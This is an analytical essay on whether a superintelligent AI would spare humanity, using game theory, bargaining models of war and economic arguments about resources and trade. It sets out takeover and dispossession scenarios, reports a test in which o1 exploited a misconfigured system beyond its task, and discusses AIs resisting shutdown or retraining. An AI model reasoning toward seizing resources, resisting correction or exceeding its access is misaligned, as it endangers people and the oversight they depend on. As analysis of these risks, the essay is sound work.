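Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million meters and orbits about 150 billion meters from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but that doesn't mean he would agree to give the money away.

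An AI that does not care about people would get nothing in return for leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, so it would fill the gap. Energy from other stars would make the gap a smaller share of the AI's energy supply, but the AI would still gain by filling it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive, which is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth.

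The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because you would be asking him for a gift, whereas humanity would be asking an AI not to take something humans already have. Many people who would never send a stranger $77 would never steal it from one either. But they hold back because they respect other people's property, and they would do the same if they were poor.

Leaving a gap would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, either. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would radiate nearly all the energy they absorbed as heat. Unless the AI directed this heat elsewhere, Earth would receive about as much energy from the collectors as it now receives from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, that would raise Earth's radiating temperature by nearly 50°C. Preventing this would probably take little of such an AI's resources, but the AI would have to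 do it deliberately.

### Why comparative advantage does not help

Perhaps comparative advantage would let people buy their sunlight by working for the AI. Yudkowsky responds with an example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns. To make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns on its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns for both countries and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, they can produce the same total with 25 hours of labor in Freedonia and 45 in Sylvania.

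But Freedonia saves only one hour by trading. If it could seize Sylvania's land with one hour of work and save three, it would gain more by conquest. Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. He similarly expects a superintelligence to get more from Earth's sunlight than from anything people could make with it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky, explains that the theory of comparative advantage assumes each side owns itself and can refuse to trade. The theory says only that both sides do better by trading than they would on their own. Horses could not refuse, and an AI that could take what it wanted would not have to let humans refuse either.

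### How much concern would be enough

These arguments are about an AI that does not care about people at all. Nate Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the biosphere for fuel or let Earth freeze as it enclosed the Sun. He adds that it would have a further motive to kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or honor gods they doubt exist.

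Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly through delay, because it would have to expand more carefully. He expects the delay to be less than a month. The speed of light gives a rough estimate of the loss. Machines leaving now could eventually reach places about 17 billion light-years away. Leaving a year later reduces that distance by about one light-year, and the volume within reach by about 3/17,000,000,000, or two parts in ten billion. A month's delay reduces the volume by about one part in 70 billion.

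Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least this much motivation, and about a 20% chance that such a small motivation would fail to protect people. Together these imply roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have the motivation and that it would be enough. Part of the 85% rests on the more speculative idea that other civilizations might reward the AI for sparing humans. In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt was less optimistic, guessing that there is about a 35% chance that the AI would care enough by itself.

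Even if humans survived, their lives might be grim. An AI that cared about them only slightly could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has.

Slight concern for humans would help less if AI systems were competing with each other. As a group, they would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but one that waited while its rivals did not could lose most of its share. Christiano considers this competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A weaker AI might also kill people because that was the easiest way to win. Vast resources available later would not remove either motive.

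A commenter on Greenblatt's notes questions whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spend even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, yet give up the humans for an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up a billionth of what it has, however much that is. People sometimes care in this way. For example, even someone who tries to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

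Soares doubts that developers could instill even this much concern, and thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He admits that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but expects it to build a version of them that it likes better. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists other ways slight concern could go wrong. For instance, an AI might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, since they are the most numerous animals.

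This is a good reason to doubt that slight concern would give people a good future. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, since keeping humans alive is much easier than giving them what they want. Sparing people would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even weak concern would be enough, if it were the right kind. But the small share needed is not evidence that an AI would have that kind of concern.

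### Whether an AI could have enough

An AI might also leave people alone because it has no use for more resources. A goal is satiable if some amount of resources is enough to achieve it, and insatiable if more always help. For example, most people want only a limited amount of oxygen, but many would take more money however rich they were.

Yudkowsky argues that companies will not stop at AI systems that are easily satisfied. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start the program with a command that revealed the secret text it was looking for. Yudkowsky expects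 similar persistence from any AI trained on hard enough problems. He compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling any emotion.

o1 pursued its goal in the test tenaciously, but the goal was satiable, because once o1 had the text there was nothing more to get. Not all game-playing programs behave like Stockfish, either. HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, learned only to maximize its chance of winning, and it is often slow to finish once a win is certain. Its developers tried penalizing slow wins, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse.

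*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also from the book's online material, gives a better argument. An AI will probably have many goals, and if even one of them is insatiable, the AI will always want more. Even a simple goal can be insatiable. An AI that wanted only to paint a car red could keep spending resources on checking the color and defending the car from anyone who might repaint it. An AI that could be satisfied might still do harm while getting what it needed. If it wanted only a few solar systems, it would still start on Earth, and might make the planet uninhabitable.

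Building an AI that dislikes effort might not help. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* points out that a lazy person who could create a tireless servant might well do so, and a lazy AI could build another AI that isn't lazy.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of the unintended preferences AI systems develop may take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them could needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. It suggests that developers consider granting these preferences if they have not caught the AI behaving dangerously, and if granting them would not make it less useful or substantially more likely to develop dangerous ambitions. This could remove some reasons for conflict, but it would not satisfy an AI that also had an insatiable goal.

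### What a larger economy changes

Wanting more is also different from being willing to risk what you have for it. Suppose an AI owns nine tenths of an economy of size T and humans own the rest. The AI can try to seize the human share, but if it fails, it loses everything. Let u(x) be its payoff from owning x units, with u(0) = 0, and let p be the chance of failure. The attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × u(T) > u(0.9T),

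so the largest risk worth taking is 1 − u(0.9T)/u(T).

The table gives this risk for three AIs. The first has a payoff of x, which rises in proportion to its resources. The second has a payoff of x/(x + 10), which reaches one half at 10 units and then levels off toward 1. The third adds 0.0001x to the second's payoff to represent a weak insatiable goal.

| AI's payoff | Economy of 10 | Economy of 1,000 | Economy of 100,000 |
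|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Levels off | 5.3% | 0.11% | 0.001% |
| Levels off, with a slight insatiable goal | 5.3% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

The size of the economy makes no difference to the first AI. The second becomes much more cautious as the economy grows, because by then it already has nearly everything it could want. The second AI would therefore be far more dangerous if a low resource ceiling kept the economy at 10 units than if a high ceiling let the economy grow.

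The third AI has both a satiable and an insatiable goal, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about mixed goals. Growth makes it more cautious at first, because the satiable goal matters most. In a very large economy, that goal is almost completely satisfied, so the insatiable goal determines what the AI does, and the AI will take nearly as much risk as the first one. A higher ceiling on growth could therefore make this AI either safer or more dangerous.

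These results assume that the human share grows with the economy. If humans instead own a fixed one unit, such as Earth, even the first AI becomes more cautious as the economy grows. The largest risk it would take falls from 10% in an economy of 10 units to 0.1% in an economy of 1,000. If it already had all the Sun's light except Earth's, it would refuse any risk above about one in two billion. But if seizing Earth carried no risk, all three AIs would do it, however large the economy was. And if people might build a rival superintelligence, as Soares fears, leaving them alone would also be risky.

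The same formulas help with the disagreement about peaches and apples. Suppose an AI gets a small bonus for letting humans keep their one unit. The first AI needs a bonus worth a whole unit, however rich it is, which is the commenter's point. The bonus the second AI needs shrinks as the economy grows, from 0.026 in an economy of 10 to 0.00001 in an economy of 1,000. The slight concern Greenblatt describes could easily be enough for the second AI.

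The ceiling on growth matters most if the AI's payoff levels off at around the largest economy the ceiling allows. An AI that a single power plant would satisfy has enough under any plausible ceiling. One that needs a thousand galaxies would keep wanting more for as long as it was confined to the solar system.

### Machines in space, people on Earth

Humans and AI might also avoid competing by using different places. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, starts from a 1934 experiment by the biologist Georgii Gause. He put two species of single-celled organism in a flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. Bardi worries that solar panels could similarly crowd out the farmland people depend on, but notes that species can share a resource if they use it in different places. Trees shade out grass in most places, but grass survives above the treeline,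 where it is too cold for trees.

For AI, the equivalent of the treeline might be the boundary between Earth and space. A solar panel in orbit near Earth receives 1,360 watts per square meter around the clock, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Even an AI that didn't care about people would therefore send all of a limited supply of panels to space if putting one there cost less than about seven times as much as installing it on the ground.

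Bardi expects AI systems to keep some solar farms and mines in Earth's sunniest regions and leave the temperate and polar regions to humans. He estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. This arrangement would be peaceful, but AI systems would mine most of the remaining minerals, and Bardi thinks humans might have to go back to farming, with a smaller population. He also expects superior minds to become merciful, but his evidence for this comes mostly from literature and religion.

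Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI does not have to choose between Earth and space. People have plenty of other land and still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can use both. This is a good objection once solar panels are plentiful, but while they are scarce, each panel used on Earth could have produced seven times as much power in orbit.

So the separation would probably be weakest at the beginning and end of the expansion. Before AI systems had factories in space, they would have to build on Earth, and Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrialization is a more plausible danger than the enclosure of the Sun. Once collectors had filled the best places around the Sun, Earth's sunlight would be worth taking again. Even if energy use grew by 30% a year, that would be about a century away.

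### What the behavior of today's AI systems can settle

Tests of current systems can show how persistently they pursue a task, whether they break rules to finish it, and whether they give up something to avoid harming people. They could also show whether a system stops when it has done enough. The o1 test is evidence about persistence, but it involved one model from 2024, which later systems have far surpassed.

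It is hard to test how an AI would behave if it could take over the world. Yudkowsky points out that people who seem unambitious have never had the chance to remake the universe, so we can infer little from their modesty about what they would do given that chance. Today's AI systems haven't had it either, but that also means nobody has observed an AI with an unlimited appetite for resources. Christiano argues that no known intelligent system could be relied on to be completely indifferent to the civilization that created it. But his main examples are humans, and an AI that learned from human writing may or may not have acquired that part of human nature.

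Researchers could offer AI systems a choice between a modest, safe reward and a larger, riskier one, and see how their preferences change as the rewards grow. That would help distinguish the three kinds of AI in the table, at least for small stakes. But the second and third kinds behave almost identically in an economy of size 10, and differ greatly only in an economy of size 100,000.

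## Why rivals over a fixed resource settle or fight

An AI that wants what humans hold may still prefer to bargain for it, because war is destructive. States have the same reason to bargain, yet they sometimes fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they do so when both sides could agree in advance to roughly what the war would decide and keep everything it would destroy.

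### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides want the same resource, and count the whole of it as 1. The first side would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the first side c₁ and the second side c₂, measured as fractions of what the resource is worth to them. On average, war gives the first side p − c₁ and the second side 1 − p − c₂.

Now suppose they settle, and the first side gets a share x. It prefers this to war if x is more than p − c₁. The second side gets 1 − x, which it prefers to war if x is less than p + c₂. Both therefore prefer any deal in which

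p − c₁ < x < p + c₂.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

For example, say an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of energy. The AI would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would use up 5 units of the AI's energy and 15 of humanity's. War would therefore leave the AI with a gain of 65 units on average and humanity with 15, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 65 and 85.

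This calculation does not require growth, so scarcity alone does not explain war. If the supply were 200 units and nothing else changed, the range would still be 20 units wide, from 135 to 155.

Scarcity can narrow the range, though, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the winner gains. If scarcity doubled the value of each unit of energy, and war mainly destroyed other things, the costs would fall to 2.5 and 7.5 units, and the range would run from 67.5% to 77.5% of the supply. Doubling the supply would give the same range as a share of the total, so both growth and scarcity can make the prize larger compared with the cost of fighting for it. If the war would mostly destroy power plants, scarcity would raise the value of what was destroyed along with the value of the prize, and the range would not narrow.

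A deal inside the range can still be terrible for one side. If the AI in the example starts with 50 units, it prefers war to keeping the current split, and humans would have to give up at least 15 units to prevent a war. In Fearon's model, a side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand asks for as much as the other will tolerate. Such a demand from the AI would dispossess humans without a war, leaving them with 15 units, no more than they could expect from fighting.

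### When the sides misjudge each other

Two sides may fail to find a deal if both are too optimistic. Suppose the first side thinks it would win with probability p, and the second thinks it would win with probability r. The first wants at least p − c₁ and the second at least r − c₂. No division satisfies both if

p + r − 1 > c₁ + c₂.

Bargaining fails when the rivals' combined overconfidence exceeds the combined cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain they would win, each demands $80.

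Rivals could avoid this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff or keep secrets. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack to them would have ruined it.

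War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose an AI and humanity have equal chances of winning 100 units, and the AI would lose 5 units by fighting, whoever wins. Humans would lose either 5 or 25, and the AI considers both equally likely. Humans will certainly accept a demand for 55 units. They will accept a demand for 75 only if fighting would lose them 25. Otherwise they will fight, and the AI will get 45 on average. The larger demand is therefore worth 60 on average, so the AI makes it and accepts a 50% risk of war. Humans could warn that they would fight, but the AI couldn't rely on the warning because they would give the same one if they were bluffing.

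Goldstein expects misjudgments like these to be unusually common between AI and humanity. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. No war of this kind has ever been fought, weapons that kill people may do nothing to computers, and researchers cannot reliably infer an AI's plans from its inner workings. The two sides would not necessarily disagree, since both might be equally unsure. But they may interpret evidence differently, and Goldstein worries that people who think of AI as permanently docile will assume they would win. An AI could correct that mistake by demonstrating its strength, though a convincing demonstration might do harm or expose its methods.

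A resource ceiling could make misjudgment more or less dangerous. Estimates of strength stay accurate for longer if neither side is building new power plants and data centers. But computers could keep getting more efficient, so the number of power plants would be a poor measure of what an AI could do. And if scarcity made the contested resource more valuable relative to the losses from fighting, less overconfidence would be enough to start a war.

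### When one side keeps getting stronger

Even with perfect information, a deal can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a resource that yields one unit a year forever. Each side values each year's unit 10% less than the previous year's, so the whole resource is worth 10 units today. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance in any later year. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1 unit.

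If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole unit this year. From next year, it only has to offer them what they could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so humans do better by attacking.

Both sides would prefer to avoid war with a permanent deal that gave humans 70% of each year's unit. The deal would be worth 7 to humans and 3 to the AI, while war has an expected value of 6 to humans and 2 to the AI. The AI would promise this today, but humans know it could demand more next year. This commitment problem leads to a preventive war.

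In general, Fearon finds that the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c₂(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c₂ is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's unit relative to this year's (0.9 in the example). The left side comes to 0.42 and the right side to 0.01. Humans attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the AI was stronger, even though they don't expect it to attack them. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing army similarly made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, although it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

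Goldstein thinks AI would create severe problems of this kind. More data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, because two sides can keep adjusting a deal when gains are gradual.

A resource ceiling could help most by weakening the motive for preventive war. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that this motive is much weaker if "the challenger's potential for growth is limited". In the example, humans would not attack if the AI's chance of winning could never rise above about 34%. A limit to growth could therefore prevent the war, contrary to the argument that limits make conflict more likely.

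But the ceiling would help only if it limited the AI's power, and a limit on total energy use might not, because an AI could still get stronger by using energy more efficiently or acquiring a larger share of it. A distant ceiling would not help much, since the balance of power could change long before the economy reached it. The danger of preventive war is greatest while humans still have a good chance of winning. If the AI's chance of winning were already 95% and about to rise to 99%, humans would do better to wait, according to the formula.

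A ceiling also makes bargaining harder when a resource is a source of military power, because giving it up weakens a side in the next round. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Energy could play the same role between humans and AI. While the supply is growing, an AI can build new power plants, but at the ceiling it can get more energy only from someone else. According to Fearon, bargaining over a source of power leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in the odds of victory. Such a jump is less likely with electricity, which is easy to hand over a little at a time, than with the only factory that can make advanced chips.

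Goldstein gives two more examples of concessions that would shift power: letting an AI improve itself and letting humans keep an off switch. Both would be hard to negotiate whether or not the economy was near its limits.

The advantage of striking first can also make promises unreliable. Suppose an AI would win 80% of the time if it attacked first, but only 55% of the time if humans did. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth less than 25% of the prize, at least one side would gain by attacking under any division. A ceiling on resources would not change the first-strike advantage. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself, since the European powers that went to war in 1914 had earlier lived in peace with the same weapons.

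### Goods that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, a position only one of them could hold. Fearon considers such indivisibility the weakest of the three explanations for war, because most disputes involve several issues and one side can usually compensate the other. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

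A lottery could settle almost any dispute over something indivisible, but the loser would have to accept the result. This is partly why Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem.

Energy and land are easy to divide, so a ceiling on them would not usually make compromise impossible, but it could if an AI needed a minimum amount. In the first example, the AI has a 70% chance of winning 100 units. Suppose it wants to carry out a project that needs 90 units and has no use for less. Humans would agree to give it at most 85, so no ordinary division works. A lottery that gave the AI a 75% chance of getting all 100 units would be better than war for both sides, but only if the AI would accept losing. The low ceiling prevents a peaceful division here, because the AI could easily have its 90 units if the total were 1,000.

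### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also worries that a war between AI and humanity would be hard to contain. He uses a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too.

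Human enemies build that confidence using focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognize. Coastlines, borders and the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons have all served as focal points. They work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so humans could not offer to spare its civilians in return for their own. Its data centers might also be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster humans would destroy if the AI attacked that city.

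This concern applies less clearly to a war over scarce resources. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may not care much about territory, which would give them less reason to fight over land. If they do want land and power plants, they have something physical to lose, and the two sides could draw borders around it. Borders might even be clearer in a world that had stopped expanding than in one where AI systems were constantly building in new places.

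### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who warned that AI could push human wages below subsistence, is more optimistic about peace. In comments on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post about a paper by Leonard Dung, he points out that standard models of war predict that rivals will usually settle even if they don't care about each other. An AI could therefore prefer trade to a takeover without having human values. He says most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade and compromise with ordinary humans, even after becoming much smarter, and he sees no good reason to expect otherwise from AI.

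Barnett is right that a bargaining range can exist between sides with very different values and strengths, but their strengths determine how much each gets. He considers it likely, and acceptable, that humans will receive less than 1% of the world's income but still live well. Living well on so small a share would require enormous growth. If income shares matched energy shares, a 1% share would give humans 0.2 terawatts at today's level of energy use, a quarter of what human bodies alone use. Even if total use grew to 1,200 terawatts, humans would get only 12, less than the 20 they use now.

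Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that humans might badly misjudge their chances. If the AI side put its chance of winning at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%, their combined overconfidence would be 49%. By Fearon's formula, the two sides' combined losses from war would then have to equal at least 49% of the prize for there to be a deal both would accept.

Dai considers a lack of trust a more likely cause of war. Humans could not know whether an AI would keep an agreement once it had become even more powerful. Dai expects that if they agreed to peace anyway, they would soon lose what they had, either gradually or all at once. Humans would consume a lot and produce little, and groups in that position have often lost their property, as landlords did after communist revolutions.

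Barnett answered that war between humans and AI is plausible, with perhaps more than a 10% chance, but not the default. People are already irrational, yet most live in peace. One reason may be that they are richer than their ancestors and have more to lose, though he isn't confident about this. If he is right, a ceiling on growth that made people poor would be more dangerous than one that only stopped them from getting richer.

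Barnett's argument makes immediate war seem less likely, but it does not solve the problem Dai describes. Humans with little chance of winning a war might accept a deal even if they expected the AI to break it. They would then settle peacefully, and the AI would dispossess them later. A ceiling on growth would prevent this only if it kept the AI from getting much stronger.

### When one side is almost certain to win

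Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems roughly as powerful as humans. He compares a far stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill. The person has no reason to negotiate with the ants because they can do so little harm. If AI improves as quickly as he expects, his analysis could apply only briefly.

One end of the bargaining range is the most the AI would leave humans to avoid war. If the total is T and the AI would lose C₁ units by fighting, this amount is (1 − p)T + C₁. The table shows how it changes as the gap widens, with C₁ set at 5 units.

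| AI's chance of winning | Total of 100 units | Total of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 3,005 |
| 99% | 6 | 105 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

If the AI has even a small chance of losing everything, a higher ceiling on growth makes it willing to leave humans much more. If it is certain to win, it will give up only as much as it would lose by fighting, however large the total. If it would also lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to bargain.

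### Promises an AI could prove

AI systems might be able to make promises that people and states cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each commit to a bargaining program and learn which program the other has chosen. A program can include conditions, so one AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, but otherwise accept any deal that gives it at least half. Developers or the AIs themselves might make such commitments possible by training the AIs further, using tools to inspect how they work, or training successors to follow a particular rule.

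In the preventive war example, a binding promise to leave humans 70% would be worth 3 to the rising AI, while war would be worth only 2. The AI would therefore have good reason to help people verify the promise, and a resource ceiling would not make verification any harder.

DiGiovanni, however, models bargaining between AIs and assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that neither has private information. Before humans could bargain with an AI on those terms, they would need inspection tools they could trust. Dai also asked how people would know that an AI's proposed safeguard was not a trick. People who controlled an AI's software could at least examine it, but an AI would have no similar way to check a government's promises.

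The ability to make binding commitments could also cause conflict. Suppose one AI commits to taking at least 50% of a resource and another commits to taking at least 70%. Bargaining will fail, and if both have also committed to fight when that happens, they will go to war even though each would have preferred a compromise.

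## Trade, taking and human leverage over AI

In Fearon's bargaining model, both sides lose something by fighting. War between humans and an AI would also end any trade between them. If that trade were valuable enough, even an AI that expected to win might prefer to leave people alive, working and in control of their property. Whether it would depends on what humans still have to sell and, once they have nothing to sell, on how much they can make the AI lose if it takes things from them.

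### Giving AI systems the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and capable AI systems toward conflict. The law treats an AI as its owner's property. If its goals differ even partly from the owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has good reason to resist. An earlier draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* turns the problem into a game with these payoffs:

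| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

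Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off would burden humans without benefiting them, so the AI would doubt that they would keep respecting it. The two sides could sign a contract not to destroy each other, but if one of them broke it, no court would remain to enforce it.

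Salib and Goldstein propose smaller bargains instead. Like corporations, AI systems would have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries (torts). An AI could then promise someone a vaccine in return for computing time, and either party could go to court if the other didn't deliver. Without property rights, anyone could take what the AI had earned. Without tort rights, people could threaten to damage the AI unless it accepted their terms.

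Salib and Goldstein are more cautious about other rights. In the draft, they argue against letting AI systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since any of these could quickly change the balance of power or hide a change in it. They also suggest that AI systems should keep their property only as long as they don't use it to become more dangerous to humans.

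### How much trade would keep the peace

In the draft's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. Either side can attack at any point, which ends the trading for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking a peaceful partner.

This calculation counts a distant trade as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just require more of them. But sometimes no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001, or 3,000. Frequent trading solves this problem. If both sides value next year's trades 10% less than this year's, 167 trades a year are enough.

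Each side also has to trust the other, because an attack is still the best response to an attack. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth V to each side, and both decide at the start whether to trade or attack. Trading is better if the chance that the other side will trade is above

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. If V is 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. More valuable trade therefore makes peace depend less on trust. This doesn't require economic growth, since two sides can exchange services indefinitely in an economy of constant size.

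Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence about people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less violence between the two groups today. But AI systems might be able to replace humans by making copies of themselves, which neither group could do to the other.

They expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable even after AI is better at everything, but like Noah Smith, they make an exception for energy. An AI searching for prime numbers, for example, would pay people to maintain its servers if it were short of chips. But they concede in the draft that if it were short of energy, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

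This supports the argument that limits lead to conflict, because a ceiling on energy could end the trade that was keeping the peace.

The published article sets aside AI systems so powerful that they may "not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think only an extremely powerful AI would fit this description, because it would have to win while losing almost nothing, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy the things it wanted. Their point about what an AI would lose by attacking is reasonable, but an AI could stop needing human work well before it became that powerful.

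### When land is worth more than the people on it

Powerful countries usually trade with weak neighbors rather than conquer them. One reason is that most income in a modern economy comes from people's work, and conquerors find it hard to make unwilling people work well. An online post on war after advanced AI argues that cheap AI labor would remove this protection. Once wages fell to the cost of running a machine, people would live on income from their property, which is much easier to steal than labor. A conqueror would not need the inhabitants, because it could run the land and factories with copies of its own AI workers.

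Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 from work and 40 from property, and an invader could keep four fifths of the property income but only a tenth of the work income. The invader would gain 32 + 6 = 38. If AI changed the split to 5 from work and 95 from property, the invader would gain 76 + 0.5 = 76.5, about twice as much, even though the country was no richer. A human government with an army of machines would have the same incentive.

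The argument shows that conquest would bring a better return, but not that the gains would exceed the losses. Small oil states live mostly on something that is easy to seize, yet most survive, partly because other countries would punish an invader. The losses an attacker would suffer protect these states far more than the value of their people's work does. Humans could be safe from AI in the same way, but only if someone could still inflict such losses on an AI that attacked.

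### Why a patient AI might tax and not steal

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that humans could be fairly safe even from an AI they could not punish or escape. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that an autocrat who expects to stay in power has reason not to take everything, because people with nothing left to gain stop producing.

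In Thompson's model, the AI can collect a tax of T every year. Or it can take everything now, which yields S in the first year and a smaller amount, s, in every later year, because people then have little reason to produce. The AI values each year's income at a fraction d of the previous year's, so a higher d means more patience. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good if

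d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is what the AI loses next year by stealing this year, discounted by one year. The right side is the extra amount it gets this year by stealing.

For example, if S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90d ≥ 70, so the AI taxes if d is at least about 0.78. An AI with d = 0.9 values the taxes at 300 and the theft at 190, so it taxes. One with d = 0.5 values the taxes at 60 and the theft at 110, so it steals.

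Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But even an AI that could live for a long time would have good reason to take what it could immediately if it expected its developer to replace it next year or a rival to overtake it.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes s is smaller than T, so that taking everything leaves the AI with less to collect later. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that comparative advantage would lead the AI to leave ordinary production to people. But if the AI could cheaply copy workers to run the farms and mines, seizing those farms and mines might bring in more each year than taxing their owners.

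Suppose the AI could earn 40 a year from the land after evicting the people who live there. With d = 0.9, the seizure would be worth 100 + 360 = 460, compared with 300 from taxes. The condition now requires d to be at least 70/60, which is impossible because d is below 1, so no level of patience would protect the residents. Greater patience now makes the seizure more attractive, because a patient AI puts more weight on the years in which it will own the land.

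Even when the AI prefers to tax people, they get nothing in return. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which the AI would keep people fed, healthy and educated as long as this increased what it could extract from them. In the model, the AI has no reason to continue once human output is worth less than the food.

Thompson also suggests that if the AI had only one chance to deal with people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. If ignoring humans is worth 8 to the AI and buying their goods is worth 10, it will pay as long as it values goods delivered later at 80% or more of their present value. But withholding work doesn't protect what already exists, such as people's land and minerals.

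Rival AIs could also help if people could leave one that took too much for one that took less. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI with no patience that humans can neither punish nor leave. In the land example, even a patient AI dispossesses people, because the resources they use have become worth more than anything they produce.

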